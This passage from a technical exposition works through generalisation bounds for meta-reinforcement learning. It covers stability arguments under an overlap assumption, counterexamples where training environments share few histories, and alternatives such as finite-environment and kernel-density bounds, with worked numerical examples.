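On the full training set, π̂₋ⱼ costs at least as much as π̂. The proof bounds the difference from both sides.

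From below, quadratic growth says that the difference is at least (λ/2)Σ w̄(h)Δ(h)².

From above, the difference can come only from maze j. On the other N − 1 mazes π̂₋ⱼ is the best policy available, so it can't do worse there than π̂. Maze j counts for only 1/N of the training average. In that maze, the costs of two policies can't be far apart if their action probabilities are similar. The choice of one action changes the total remaining cost by at most C_max T, so a difference of Δ(h) after history h contributes at most B·Δ(h), where B = C_max T√|A| and |A| is the number of actions. The factor √|A| converts the distance between two sets of action probabilities into the sum of their absolute differences. (For small λ, B is also large enough to cover the change in the penalty.) Putting the two sides together gives

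$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_h \bar w(h)\,\Delta(h)^2 \;\le\; \hat{\mathcal{L}}^{\lambda}(\hat\pi_{-j})-\hat{\mathcal{L}}^{\lambda}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{B}{N}\sum_h w_j(h)\,\Delta(h).$$

The left side grows with the square of the difference between the policies, and the right side only in proportion to it. If both sides had the same weights, the difference would have to be small. For example, if Δ(h) had the same value Δ everywhere and the weights summed to 1, then (λ/2)Δ² ≤ BΔ/N, so Δ could be at most 2B/(λN).

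But the two sides weight histories differently, since the left side averages over the training mixture and the right side counts only histories from maze j. The two policies could differ greatly after histories that are common in maze j but rare in the mixture, and the inequality would still hold.

Overlap rules this out. Under Assumption 1, a history is at most D times as likely in maze j as in any other training maze, so it is also at most D times as likely there as in their average:

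$$\sum_h w_j(h)\,\Delta(h) \;\le\; D\sum_h \bar w(h)\,\Delta(h).$$

Both sides of the earlier inequality now refer to the training mixture. Write X for the sum on the right, the average difference between the two policies. Since the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, (λ/2)X² ≤ (BD/N)X, and therefore

$$X \;\le\; \frac{2BD}{\lambda N}.$$

This shows that the policies are close on average over the training mixture. Uniform stability requires more, namely that their costs be close in every environment M that the generator can produce. The difference in cost in M is at most B·Σ w_M(h)Δ(h), which again has the wrong weights. Using overlap again, this time to compare M with the mixture, gives a limit of B·D·X. Substituting the limit on X gives the stability parameter

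$$\beta = \frac{\kappa}{N}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{2D^2C_{\max}^2T^2|A|}{\lambda}.$$

κ contains D² because the proof pays a factor of D to pass from maze j to the mixture, and another to pass from the mixture to the test maze.

The proof needs a correction where it bounds the square of an average by the average of the squares. In this form, the inequality holds only if the weights sum to 1. Here they sum to T + 1, because the sum runs over histories of every length from 0 to T and the probabilities of the histories of each length sum to 1. The correction multiplies κ by T + 1 and leaves the role of D unchanged.

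The order of the steps also makes the bound looser. The proof converts the weights first and then compares the average with the squares. Reversing these steps applies overlap to the squared differences, under a square root. Each conversion then contributes a factor of √D instead of D, so κ contains D instead of D². This makes κ much smaller when D is large, but D still has to be finite.

### What happens without the assumption

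Some relation between maze j and the training mixture holds even without overlap. Maze j is one of the N mazes in the mixture, so a history that has probability w_j(h) in maze j has probability at least w_j(h)/N in the mixture. N can therefore take the place of D when converting the weights from maze j to the mixture. But the limit on X then becomes

$$X \;\le\; \frac{2B\,N}{\lambda N} = \frac{2B}{\lambda}.$$

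The two factors of N cancel, so the limit no longer shrinks as the developers add mazes. With costs of at most 1 per step, ten steps, four actions and λ = 0.1, the limit is 400. The distance between two sets of action probabilities can't exceed √2 anyway, so a limit of 400 doesn't constrain it.

The failure is real, not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose maze j contains a corridor that no other training maze has. With maze j in the training set, the policy learns the best way through the corridor. The corridor's histories have a weight of only about 1/N, but that weight scales the costs and the penalty there equally, so the learner balances the two exactly as if maze j were the only maze. Without maze j, no training history comes from inside the corridor, so neither the training cost nor the penalty depends on what the policy does there. The new policy might walk into a wall until the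 episode ends, and its cost in maze j can differ from the original policy's by an amount that does not depend on N.

k nearest neighbours behaves similarly. It labels a new example by a vote among the k most similar training examples. Removing one training example affects only the new examples near it, a fraction of about k/N. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that the average change in loss is therefore of order 1/N, but that the method has no useful uniform stability, because its answer can change completely for some new examples. An average over environments can obscure the corridor in the same way, while uniform stability accounts for it because the definition covers every possible example.

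### Coverage by the training mixture

Assumption 1 compares every pair of environments in both directions. The calculation for a given training set uses only a one-way comparison between a single environment and the training mixture. It requires that no history be much less likely under the mixture than under the single environment. The mixture may also produce many histories that the single environment can't.

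This difference can be large. Suppose mazes are identical except for one door, which is always open in half of them and always locked in the other half. D is then infinite. But if the training set contains equal numbers of both kinds, every history from either kind of maze is at least half as likely in the mixture as in that maze. Replacing D with 2 therefore gives a valid limit on how much the policy changes.

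The advantage shrinks when the mazes vary in many independent ways. With ten such doors, a given maze shares its combination of open and locked doors with only about one in 1,024 of the others. If the robot tries all ten doors, the resulting history is about 1,024 times as likely in that maze as under the mixture.

Coverage of this kind can't simply replace Assumption 1 in the theorem, because uniform stability has to hold for every possible training set, including the extremely unlikely one made up of N copies of the same locked-door maze. The mixture for that set is identical to the one maze, so it can cover every other maze only if Assumption 1 holds.

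A weaker form of stability avoids this difficulty. Bousquet and Elisseeff define pointwise hypothesis stability as the change in the loss on the removed example itself, averaged over training sets. If this average is at most β₂, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \hat{\mathcal{L}}(\hat\pi) + \sqrt{\frac{b^2 + 12\,b\,N\beta_2}{2N\delta}}.$$

For this theorem, it would be enough for the training mixture to cover each of its own mazes within a moderate factor in all but very rare training sets. However, the bound worsens faster as the required confidence rises, because the formula contains 1/δ, whereas the theorem for uniform stability contains ln(1/δ). At 95% confidence, 1/δ is 20 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. At 99.9% confidence, they are 1,000 and about 7.

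Even so, the mixture can cover a training maze well only if other training mazes produce similar histories. If every training maze has its own corridor, each is covered only by its own 1/N share of the mixture, and the argument fails as before.

### The regret bound

The stability parameter κ/N can now go into the theorem for uniform stability, with b = C_max T as the largest possible total cost. To turn the result into a bound on regret, Tamar and colleagues also have to account for the regulariser and for chance variation in the cost of the Bayes-optimal policy. The result is their Corollary 1. With the constants that follow from the steps above, and leaving out the correction factor of T + 1, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

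$$\mathcal{R}_T(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \lambda T \;+\; \frac{2\kappa}{N} \;+\; \big(4\kappa + 2C_{\max}T\big)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The term λT comes from the regulariser. The policy minimises the regularised cost instead of the actual cost, so its training cost can exceed that of the Bayes-optimal policy by up to λT, the largest possible penalty. More training mazes do not reduce this term.

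The term 2κ/N limits how much lower the policy's cost is, in expectation, on its training mazes than on new ones. It is tiny whenever the rest of the bound is useful.

The last term accounts for unlucky training sets. Its 4κ part comes from the policy's dependence on the sample. Its 2C_max T part is the variation that would remain if the policy did not depend on the sample, half of it for the trained policy and half for the Bayes-optimal one.

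Making λ smaller reduces the first term but increases κ, so no choice of λ makes both small. With the best λ for each N, the bound is proportional to D/N^(1/4). Halving the bound therefore takes sixteen times as many mazes, as does keeping it the same when D doubles.

For a numerical example, let the cost per step be at most 1, with ten steps, four actions, λ = 0.1 and 95% confidence. Total cost lies between 0 and 10, so regret can't exceed 10. The price of the regulariser is 1. Suppose the developers also want the main sampling term, 4κ√(ln(1/δ)/(2N)), to be no more than 1. This requires

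$$N \;\ge\; 8\,\kappa^2\ln(1/\delta), \qquad \kappa = 8{,}000\,D^2.$$

If transition probabilities differ by at most 10% between mazes, D is at most about 2.6 over ten steps, and the formula requires about 7 × 10¹⁰ mazes. Generating that many at one per second would take over two thousand years. If a transition can be twice as likely in one maze as in another, D can reach 1,024, and the requirement rises to about 1.7 × 10²¹ mazes. The required number of mazes grows as the fourth power of D, because κ contains D² and N grows as κ².

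The usual Procgen protocol uses 200 levels. With 200 mazes and D = 2.6, the main sampling term is about 19,000. Regret can't be more than 10, so the bound is correct but useless. Including the factor T + 1 multiplies κ by 11 and the required number of mazes by 121.

Besides overlap, worst-case assumptions at several points in the proof make these numbers large. For instance, the proof assumes that any change in the action probabilities after any history could affect the whole remaining cost. Even if D = 1, where all mazes behave identically and one is enough for training, the formula still requires about 1.5 billion mazes.

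### Sharper theorems for stable learners

Part of the fourth power comes from the 2002 stability theorem, in which κ multiplies 1/√N although the stability parameter is κ/N. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that the gap is at most of order √((β + 1/N) ln(1/δ)) for losses between 0 and 1. With β = κ/N, the number of mazes needed for a given gap grows in proportion to κ instead of κ², and therefore as D² instead of D⁴. This result was already available when Tamar and colleagues wrote their paper.

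*Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) improved the theorem further, reducing the contribution of stability to the gap to order β ln N ln(1/δ), with a separate term of order b√(ln(1/δ)/N) for ordinary sampling variation. *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) reports that Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen have since removed the factor ln N. Their result has explicit constants, so the example can be repeated. The table shows how many mazes are needed to keep the part of the gap that depends on κ to 1, using κ = 8,000D² in both columns.

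| Overlap constant D | Mazes required by the 2002 theorem | Mazes required by the 2026 theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 10⁹ | 4.3 million |
| 2.6 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 29 million |
| 1,024 | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 4.5 × 10¹² |

At D = 2.6, the required number of mazes falls by a factor of more than two thousand, to a number that a fast generator could produce. At D = 1,024 it falls much further, but is still in the trillions. The sharper theorem also permits a smaller λ, because κ/N shrinks faster than κ/√N as the training set grows. The regulariser's contribution to the bound can then shrink along with the rest, at about 1/√N instead of 1/N^(1/4).

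For any number of examples and any stability parameter, Dewasurendra constructs a learning problem in which the gap matches the new upper bound up to a constant factor, so a theorem about stable learners in general can't improve the bound much further. The constructed learner is artificial and unrelated to policies, and its number of input features typically grows exponentially with the number of examples. Regularised policies might therefore do better than this worst case, but a proof would have to use some property of the policies besides uniform stability and a limit on the loss.

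The sharper theorems also do not remove the overlap assumption. They take β as given, and the argument that β is of order 1/N requires D to be finite. If a maze can produce histories that no other maze can, β may not shrink at all as N grows, in which case the 2026 theorem gives no better guarantee than the one from 2002.

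## What fails when environments share few histories or none

The stability argument requires D to be finite, but another proof might not. Counterexamples can show the limits of any proof, because they describe environments in which a trained policy does badly regardless of the analysis.

### A serial number at the entrance

Suppose every maze has a sign at its entrance showing a serial number between 1 and a trillion. The robot reads the sign and then takes the left or the right door. One door leads to the target, and taking the other incurs a loss of 1. The generator contains a table of the correct door for each number, which the programmer filled in by tossing a fair coin for every entry.

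After training on a million of these mazes, the ERM policy takes the correct door in all of them, so its training cost is zero. But the probability that a new maze has one of the training numbers is at most one in a million. For any other number, the training cost doesn't depend on which door the policy takes. A policy that takes the correct door for every training number is therefore an ERM policy whether it always goes left or always goes right for the other numbers.

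A better training method can't solve this problem. A second generator could have a table that agrees with the first on the million training numbers and has the opposite door for every other number. Both generators can produce the same training data, and any method trained on that data gives the same policy whichever generator it came from. If the policy goes left with probability p after some new number, its expected loss there is p under one table and 1 − p under the other. These add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. The Bayes-optimal policy for each generator has zero loss, because the prior includes the table. The trained policy's regret is therefore about 1/2 or more for at least one of the two generators.

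This depends on the table being fixed in advance. If the generator tossed a new coin each time it made a maze, the same number could appear with either door. Every policy, including the Bayes-optimal one, would then have an expected loss of 1/2, so regret would be zero. Generalisation fails with the fixed table because there is a rule to learn, but it can't be inferred from the training data.

With two doors, a policy that guesses on new numbers is wrong only half the time on average, whichever table applies. Guessing is much less useful in longer tasks. If the robot has to choose correctly among four exits at each of ten junctions, a random route succeeds about once in a million attempts.

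D is infinite here, as in every contextual MDP where the agent observes a unique identifier. Kirk and colleagues suspected that the contextual structure alone is not enough to guarantee performance, and the two tables prove this for cases where the agent observes such an identifier.

The failure in this example requires both an infinite D and far more environments than training samples. If there were only a hundred serial numbers, a training set of 1,000 mazes would miss any given number with a probability of about 0.004%. Average regret would be tiny, even though no two mazes with different numbers share a history.

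### A binary code with rare errors

The problem can remain even when a little noise gives every history a nonzero probability in training. Tamar and colleagues show this with a lower bound on regret, their Proposition 2. A slightly simplified version of their example has 2^T environments, each with its own code of T binary digits. The agent sees one digit per step, and each digit is wrong with a small probability ε. When the last digit appears, the agent chooses between two actions, one with zero cost and one with the maximum cost. As with the serial numbers, a coin toss decided in advance which action is right in each environment.

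Every environment can now produce every code, so D is finite. Let T = 10 and ε = 0.005, which gives 1,024 environments.

The Bayes-optimal policy takes the right action for the code it sees, so it can fail only if at least one digit is wrong. The probability of that is at most the sum of the ten digits' error probabilities, Tε = 0.05, so the policy's expected cost is at most 5% of the maximum. The actual figure is about half that, because an incorrect code still leads to the right action about half the time.

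Now suppose the developers draw 1,024 training environments. Since they draw at random, some environments come up more than once and others not at all. The probability that a given environment never comes up is

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{1024}\Big)^{1024} \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.37,$$

so about 377 of the 1,024 are missing. This isn't the result of an unlucky draw, since the number typically varies by only about ten from one training set to the next.

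When the ERM policy observes the code of a missing environment, a training environment could also have produced that history through an error. Nearly every missing code differs by a single digit from at least one training code. To minimise training loss, the policy must therefore treat the missing code as a garbled version of the closest training codes and take the action that is right for them. But the coin tosses were independent, so this action is wrong in the missing environment half the time.

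As a fraction of the maximum cost, the regret with N training environments is approximately

$$\mathcal{R} \approx (1-\varepsilon)^T\cdot\frac12\Big(1-\frac{1}{2^T}\Big)^{N}.$$

The first factor, about 95%, is the probability that all ten digits are correct. It appears because an incorrect code harms the trained policy and the Bayes-optimal one roughly equally. The rest is half the proportion of missing environments, or 0.184. The regret is therefore about 0.17, and it approaches 0.184 as ε goes to zero.

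D is enormous in this example. A correct digit is 0.995/0.005 = 199 times as likely as a wrong one, so for two environments whose codes differ in every digit, the ratio reaches 199^10, or about 10^23. (The cost of the final action comes after the last decision, so it is not part of any history on which the policy acts.)

The number of training environments needed grows exponentially with the length of the code. With ten digits, 5,000 training environments would reduce the regret to about 0.4% of the maximum cost. With twenty digits, the same number would leave out 99.5% of the environments, and the trained policy would do little better than guessing. No guarantee that holds for every prior can avoid this growth.

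But the example does not show that D is the right measure of difficulty. If ε falls from 0.005 to 0.00005, D rises from 10^23 to about 10^43, while the number of training environments needed hardly changes, because it depends on how many environments there are, not on how sharply their histories differ. The upper bound from the stability proof is also very loose here. For D = 10^23 and the settings used earlier, it would require more than 10^100 training environments, whereas a few thousand are enough.

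A second episode in the same environment weakens the example. Once the agent has seen the cost of one action, it knows which action is right and no longer needs the code. The ERM policy also makes this inference, because every code is possible in every training environment, so for each code the training data include cases in which an action was costly. The policy therefore loses at most one episode's cost. Although the second episode makes the task easier, it also makes D infinite, because costs from the first episode are now part of the history, and two environments with opposite right actions can't produce the same cost for the same action.

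In the serial-number mazes, a second episode doesn't reliably help the ERM policy. Once the robot has seen a new serial number and tried a wrong door, it has a history that no training maze could have produced. Minimising training cost therefore doesn't determine whether it switches doors or repeats its mistake. Policies that learn during the test can avoid repeating the mistake, but only if something other than training cost ensures that they do.

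### Memorising exact payouts

If a separate coin toss sets the right action in each environment, knowing the right action in one doesn't help predict it in another. Generalisation can also fail when a simple rule works in every environment, as Tamar and colleagues show with rewards that can take any value in a continuous range.

For example, each environment could be a pair of slot machines, A and B. Each machine pays the same amount on every pull, and the generator draws the two amounts independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent has ten pulls. The Bayes-optimal policy pulls A first and stays with it if it pays more than 0.75. Otherwise it tries B and pulls the better machine from then on. This policy earns about 6.41 on average.

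The ERM policy can do better than this on its training pairs. No two training pairs have exactly the same payout on A, so the first pull identifies the pair. The policy can then play the better machine for the remaining nine pulls without trying the other one first, earning about 6.5.

In a new pair, A's payout will almost surely differ from every training payout. Training therefore doesn't determine what the policy does after the first pull on a new pair, however many training pairs there are. One ERM policy has memorised the right choice for every training pair but, on any other pair, tries both machines and then keeps to the worse one. It earns about 3.67 on new pairs, less than the 5 it would earn by pulling machines at random.

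Environments can share histories if costs are restricted to a finite set, as Tamar and colleagues do in their main results, but the amount of overlap depends on the number of possible values and the size of the training set. With ten equally likely payout levels there are 100 possible pairs, and a training set of 1,000 draws contains nearly all of them. With a thousand levels there are a million pairs, and the same training set contains at most 0.1% of them.

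Some learners can succeed in the slot machine example, but none can in the serial number example. If the developers considered only policies that try both slot machines and then compare the payouts, the trained policy would handle new pairs as well as old ones. ERM fails on the slot machines because it chooses among all possible policies, and its training objective does not favour a sensible rule over a lookup table.

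### The largest ratio as the exact price of transfer

In all these examples, a policy can make serious mistakes after histories that have little or no weight in training. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) calculates how much damage such mistakes can do. The paper is about agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, but the basic argument applies to any loss that depends on the history.

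Fix a policy π and compare one environment M with the training mixture. Let w_M(h) be the probability of history h in M, and w̄(h) its probability under the mixture. Let f(h) be any non-negative loss, such as 1 if the policy chooses badly after h and 0 if it doesn't. Define Γ as the largest ratio between the two probabilities:

$$\Gamma = \max_h \frac{w_M(h)}{\bar w(h)}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \sum_h w_M(h)f(h) \;\le\; \Gamma \sum_h \bar w(h)f(h).$$

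The inequality holds because it holds for each history separately. If the entire loss falls on the history with the largest ratio, the loss in M is exactly Γ times the training loss, so no smaller factor works for every f. If a history has a probability of 0.2 in M and 0.0001 in the mixture, a mistake there adds 0.0001 to the training loss and 0.2 to the loss in M, which is 2,000 times as much. If the mixture can't produce the history at all, a mistake made only there leaves the training loss at zero while the loss in M is positive, so no finite factor works.

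If losses can fall on any history, a small training loss alone can give a guarantee for every environment only if Γ is finite. Γ is finite whenever D is, because Γ is never larger than D.

When M is one of N equally weighted training environments, Γ can't exceed N. Suwandi shows that each history's ratio is the factor by which it raises M's probability under Bayes' rule. Suppose M is one of 1,000 training mazes. A history that raises M's probability from 0.1% to 2% has a ratio of 20, and only a history that identifies the maze with certainty has a ratio of 1,000. A rare environment therefore causes no extra difficulty until the history provides evidence for it. The limit of N doesn't apply if M is not in the training set.

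If one policy collects the training data and another is used afterwards, the difference between the policies also affects overlap. In one of Suwandi's examples, an agent takes an action that was rare in training and then learns which environment it is in. If that action occurred in 1% of training episodes and the environment makes up 1% of the mixture, the histories that follow are 10,000 times as likely at test time as in training. The two kinds of rarity multiply even though the agent acts before it can identify the environment.

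Optimising against an imperfect model can lead an agent to exactly the history where the model's error does the most harm, even if that history is very rare in the training data. Suppose an agent chooses a sequence of 20 binary actions and then receives a reward of 1 or 0. Its model correctly predicts a success probability of 1/2 for every sequence except one, for which it predicts 3/4 when the true value is 1/4. Training data from random actions contain this sequence in about one episode in a million, so the model's average error, measured as a KL divergence, is less than a millionth of a bit per episode. But the agent picks this sequence because it has the highest predicted reward, and so succeeds with probability 1/4 instead of the 1/2 that any other sequence would give.

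Another objection is that the prior in such examples is artificial. Suwandi addresses it with a prior that covers all environments a computer program can simulate and halves an environment's weight for each additional bit in its shortest program. For infinitely many environments under this one prior, a model with a fixed training error can have an extra prediction error that grows as fast as the inverse of the environment's weight. Each added bit can therefore double the error, provided the episode is long enough for it to accumulate. The prior isn't designed to produce these errors, but the proof does construct a different faulty model for each environment. It therefore shows that a small training error doesn't rule out such models, but not that training produces them.

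The necessity of Γ also depends on allowing any loss at all. Suwandi points out that a particular reward function, or a restricted family of models, may not need a finite Γ. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, for instance, even a complete failure in an episode can cost no more than 1. For an agent that estimates a policy's average reward with a learned model, the paper proves that

$$\text{error in the estimate} \;\le\; \delta(c) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,c\,\eta}\qquad\text{for every } c\ge 1.$$

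Here η is the model's training error in bits, and δ(c) is the probability that the policy reaches a situation more than c times as likely under the policy as in training. Suppose 1% of the policy's episodes enter a corridor that training never covered, and every other situation is at most 100 times as likely as in training. With a training error of a millionth of a bit, the estimate is wrong by at most 0.016, even though the corridor makes the largest probability ratio infinite. The δ(c) term can't be removed, because a corridor that the policy enters with probability q can cause an error of q even when the training error is zero.

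This bound limits an average over the environments in the mixture. If one environment makes up 1% of that mixture, all the episodes that enter the corridor could come from it. The estimate could then be completely wrong for that environment and still be accurate on average.

### Known structure between histories

With the serial numbers and the binary codes, the right action can vary freely between environments. Developers often know more than this about their environments, and that knowledge can matter more than D.

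Suppose the developers of the binary-code example know that the right action depends on only one of the ten digits, but not which one. They then have 22 rules to consider, two for each digit (depending on which action a 1 calls for) and two that always take the same action. The bound for K candidate classifiers applies to these rules, with cost as a fraction of the maximum in place of the error rate. With K = 22, 1,024 training environments and 95% confidence, the margin is about 5.5 percentage points. Without this knowledge, the developers have to allow for all 2^1024 possible tables of codes and actions. The margin rises to 59 percentage points, which is useless when guessing has an expected cost of 50% of the maximum. D is about 10^23 in both cases, because the digits appear with the same probabilities.

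Structure can help even if D is infinite. If even serial numbers always meant the left door and odd numbers the right, a robot that learned this rule would succeed on numbers it had never seen. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) uses a different kind of structure. It assumes that each episode is a fixed function of the policy and some outside random numbers, so the theory of supervised learning can be applied to give guarantees.

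Training data alone can't show that such structure exists. A table could follow the odd–even rule for all million training numbers and break it for every other number, and the training data would look the same as if the rule always held. The developers need some other reason to believe that the rule holds beyond the training numbers, such as knowing how the generator works.

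## Guarantees that do without the overlap assumption, and what they require instead

Suppose developers finish training a robot and then test it in 1,000 fresh mazes from the same generator, with a total cost between 0 and 10 in each. By the bound for K candidate classifiers, with K = 1 and cost in place of error, the robot's expected cost in a new maze is, with 95% confidence, at most 0.39 above its average in the fresh mazes. This holds even if no two mazes can produce the same history, because the fresh mazes and the next maze are independent draws from one prior. Mazes with unfamiliar histories therefore come up in the test about as often as they will in use, and each affects the average cost only in proportion to its probability.

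Such a test doesn't limit the cost in any particular maze. If the robot reaches the target in all 1,000, the developers can be 95% confident that it fails in at most 0.3% of mazes, but it may fail completely in those. The test also comes after training, so it can't show in advance that training on N mazes will produce a good policy. Several theorems do show this without assuming overlap of histories, but each needs some other condition on the policies, the prior or the test.

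### Finitely many policies

With finitely many cost levels, there are finitely many histories and therefore finitely many deterministic policies. Proposition 1 of Tamar and colleagues treats every one of them as a candidate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of the ERM policy satisfies

$$\mathcal{R}_T(\hat\pi) \;\le\; C_{\max}T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2K/\delta)}{N}}, \qquad K \approx |A|^{(|S||A||C|)^T}.$$

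The exponent in K is roughly the number of histories, since a policy picks one of |A| actions after each history. The proof doesn't need the overlap assumption because it considers one fixed policy at a time. A fixed policy's average cost over N independent mazes approaches its expected cost as N grows, whether or not the mazes share histories.

The difficulty is that K can be very large. With 5 states, 2 actions, 2 cost levels and five steps, there are about 20⁵ = 3.2 million histories, so ln K is about 2.2 million. If each step costs at most 1, the total cost is at most 5, and a bound of 1, a fifth of that maximum, requires about 1.1 × 10⁸ training environments. With ten steps, a bound of a fifth of the maximum requires 3.5 × 10¹⁴.

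Part of this comes from counting policies separately when they differ only on histories they never encounter. A deterministic policy that turns left at the first step never encounters a history in which it turned right, so we can ignore what it would do there. Histories then branch only on states and costs, ten ways per step instead of twenty, and a policy for the five-step problem has to specify 55,555 choices instead of 3.2 million. The required number of environments falls to about 1.9 million. It still grows exponentially with T, and the binary-code example shows that no bound that holds for all priors can avoid this growth.

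For a problem this small, assuming overlap doesn't help. Even if no transition probability differs by more than 10% between environments, Corollary 1 with λ = 0.1 needs about 1.6 × 10⁸ environments to bring its main sampling term down to 1. Overlap becomes useful in longer episodes, because each extra step multiplies D⁴ by about 1.5 but multiplies the number of choices by ten. Tamar and colleagues compare the two bounds by comparing D² with (|S||A||C|)^T, but Proposition 1 takes the square root of the second quantity, so their comparison makes the overlap bound look better than it is.

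### Finitely many environments

If the generator can produce only finitely many mazes, the likely ones recur in the training set. Removing one copy of a maze that appears fifty times changes the trained policy very little, because forty-nine copies remain. Corollary 2 of Tamar and colleagues uses this fact together with pointwise hypothesis stability, which measures only the average change in cost on the removed maze.

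Without overlap, the uniform stability argument failed because a maze's histories might have a weight of only 1/N in the training mixture. Here, maze j has probability P(M_j) under the prior, and its share of the training set is at least half of that with probability at least 1 − exp(−N P(M_j)/8). Each of its histories is then at least P(M_j)/2 times as likely in the mixture as in maze j, so 2/P(M_j) replaces D. The proof requires this conversion only once because it measures the change in cost in maze j rather than in another test maze.

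Let P_min be the probability of the least likely maze. Removing one training maze then changes the expected cost in that maze, averaged over training sets, by at most

$$\beta_2 = \frac{4\,C_{\max}^2T^2|A|}{\lambda N P_{\min}} + C_{\max}T\,e^{-NP_{\min}/8}.$$

(The proof again treats weights that sum to T + 1 as if they summed to 1, so the first term should be T + 1 times larger.) Leaving out smaller terms, the regret of the regularised policy satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

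$$\mathcal{R}_T(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2\lambda T + \sqrt{\frac{C_{\max}^2T^2}{2\delta N} + \frac{24\,C_{\max}^3T^3|A|}{\delta\lambda N P_{\min}}}.$$

The bound no longer contains D, and T appears only in powers up to the third. However, P_min can't be larger than one divided by the number of environments. The binary codes have 2^T environments, so their P_min is at most 2^-T, which makes the bound grow exponentially in T again.

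With 100 equally likely mazes, ten steps, four actions, costs of at most 1 per step, λ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, keeping the square-root term to 1 still takes about 1.9 billion training mazes. If λ shrinks as N^(−1/3), the whole bound shrinks at that rate, so the policy approaches the Bayes-optimal one. Halving the bound then takes eight times as many mazes. Tamar and colleagues also give an example with λ = 1, in which the first term is 2T. Regret can't exceed C_max T, so the bound in that example is informative only if a single step can cost more than 2.

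P_min is also out of place in a bound on an average. A maze with a probability of one in a billion makes the bound useless, although failing there completely would raise the average cost by only a billionth of the maximum. Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, obtained a bound without P_min. They take each maze's share of the training set as an estimate of its probability and use the policy that is Bayes-optimal for these estimates. This is exactly the ERM policy, with no regulariser. If there are m possible mazes, a standard inequality for estimated proportions gives

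$$\mathcal{R}_T(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2C_{\max}T\sqrt{\frac{2\,\big[(m+1)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)\big]}{N}}.$$

(The published version is slightly looser.) For the 100 mazes, about 58,000 training mazes are now enough to keep regret to 1. For the ten-digit codes, the formula requires about 570,000 training environments to keep regret to 10% of the maximum cost. About 1,600 are actually enough, so the formula is pessimistic, but far less so than the bound based on D.

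The ERM policy has this guarantee even though it is not uniformly stable. In the example with 101 mazes, replacing one maze made the policy turn right everywhere instead of left. But replacing one maze can cause this switch only when the two turns do about equally well on the training set. If the training set is large, they also do about equally well on average over the prior, so the switch hardly affects regret.

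### A smooth prior

If every maze has its own slip probability, drawn from a continuous range, no maze recurs. Rimon and colleagues handle this case by describing each environment with d numerical parameters and assuming that the prior has a density f that varies smoothly with them. They estimate f by kernel density estimation, which places a small bell-shaped bump on the parameters of each training environment and averages the bumps. They then find the Bayes-optimal policy for the estimate f̂, so training includes environments that lie between the sampled ones.

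The regret of this policy satisfies

$$\mathcal{R}_T \;\le\; 2C_{\max}T\int \big|f(\theta)-\hat f(\theta)\big|\,d\theta.$$

The integral is the L1 error of the estimate. Replacing f with f̂ changes any policy's expected cost by at most C_max T times this error, because the total cost in any environment is at most C_max T. The trained policy is optimal under f̂, so the proof applies this bound twice, once to the trained policy and once to the policy that is optimal under f, which gives the factor 2. The proof never compares histories from different environments, so the environments don't need to share any.

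Besides the N simulators, this requires the developers to know the parameters of every training environment and to be able to build a working environment from any other parameter values.

They also need a prior with few parameters. If the density has a bounded slope, the L1 error after n training environments is of order

$$\left(\frac{\ln n}{n}\right)^{1/(2+d)}.$$

With n = 1,000, this factor is 0.19 for one parameter and 0.66 for ten. With ten parameters, reducing it to 0.19 takes about ten billion environments. The five-state problem has 70 parameters if every transition and cost probability can vary freely. In that case, the factor is still 0.8 with 1.1 × 10⁸ environments, the number Proposition 1 requires to keep regret to 1.

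The constants in front of the factor are also large. For a triangular prior on an interval of length 1, the theorem's bound falls below the maximum possible cost only after about 12 million training environments. A uniform prior on an interval doesn't meet the smoothness condition, because its density drops abruptly to zero at both ends. The L1 inequality still applies to it, because only the bumps near the ends misplace any significant probability.

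In exchange, the bound grows only linearly with T, whereas the overlap bound can grow exponentially. Rimon and colleagues conclude that assuming overlap is better for short episodes with a finite one-step ratio, and that density estimation is better for long episodes with few parameters.

When environments have many parameters but nearly all of the variation lies along a few directions, developers can find those directions by principal component analysis and estimate the density only along them. The exponent then depends on the number of these directions instead of d. A second error term, proportional to T², accounts for the variation left out, and part of this term doesn't shrink as n grows.

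This version also requires that a small change in the parameters only slightly alter the joint probabilities of the next state and cost. Rimon and colleagues explain that similar costs aren't enough, because a policy that uses the history can react quite differently to two nearly equal costs, as the policy that memorised slot-machine payouts did. A goal with a sharp edge violates the condition, because moving the goal slightly completely changes the cost at points on its edge.

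### Training on imagined environments

Rimon and colleagues tested the idea with VariBAD, which uses one neural network to compress the history into a short list of numbers and another to predict rewards from those numbers. They treated the list at the end of each episode as an estimate of the environment's parameters and applied kernel density estimation to these lists. They then sampled new lists from the estimated density to define "dream environments", for which the second network predicted the rewards. They trained the policy on a mixture of real and dream environments.

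The agent had to find a goal hidden somewhere on a half circle. It had two episodes of 100 steps in each environment, so a good policy searches along the arc in the first and heads straight for the goal in the second. In the original VariBAD experiments, the agent trained on newly drawn environments throughout. Here it trained only on a fixed sample of 10, 20, 30 or 40. The researchers evaluated each policy on 50 other environments and repeated the experiment with 15 random seeds.

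Dream environments raised the average return with 20 and 30 training environments. With 10, both versions generalised badly, and with 40, ordinary VariBAD was already close to optimal. The paper describes the gain as modest. Dream environments made from random weighted averages of the real ones did no better than ordinary VariBAD. A likely reason is that an average of several points on a half circle lies inside it, where there are no goals.

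The experiment supports the theory only indirectly, because the networks approximate the parameters and the Bayes-optimal policy. It does show how pessimistic the bound is, since forty environments were enough for a prior with one parameter, while the theorem requires millions.

### Restricted classes of policies

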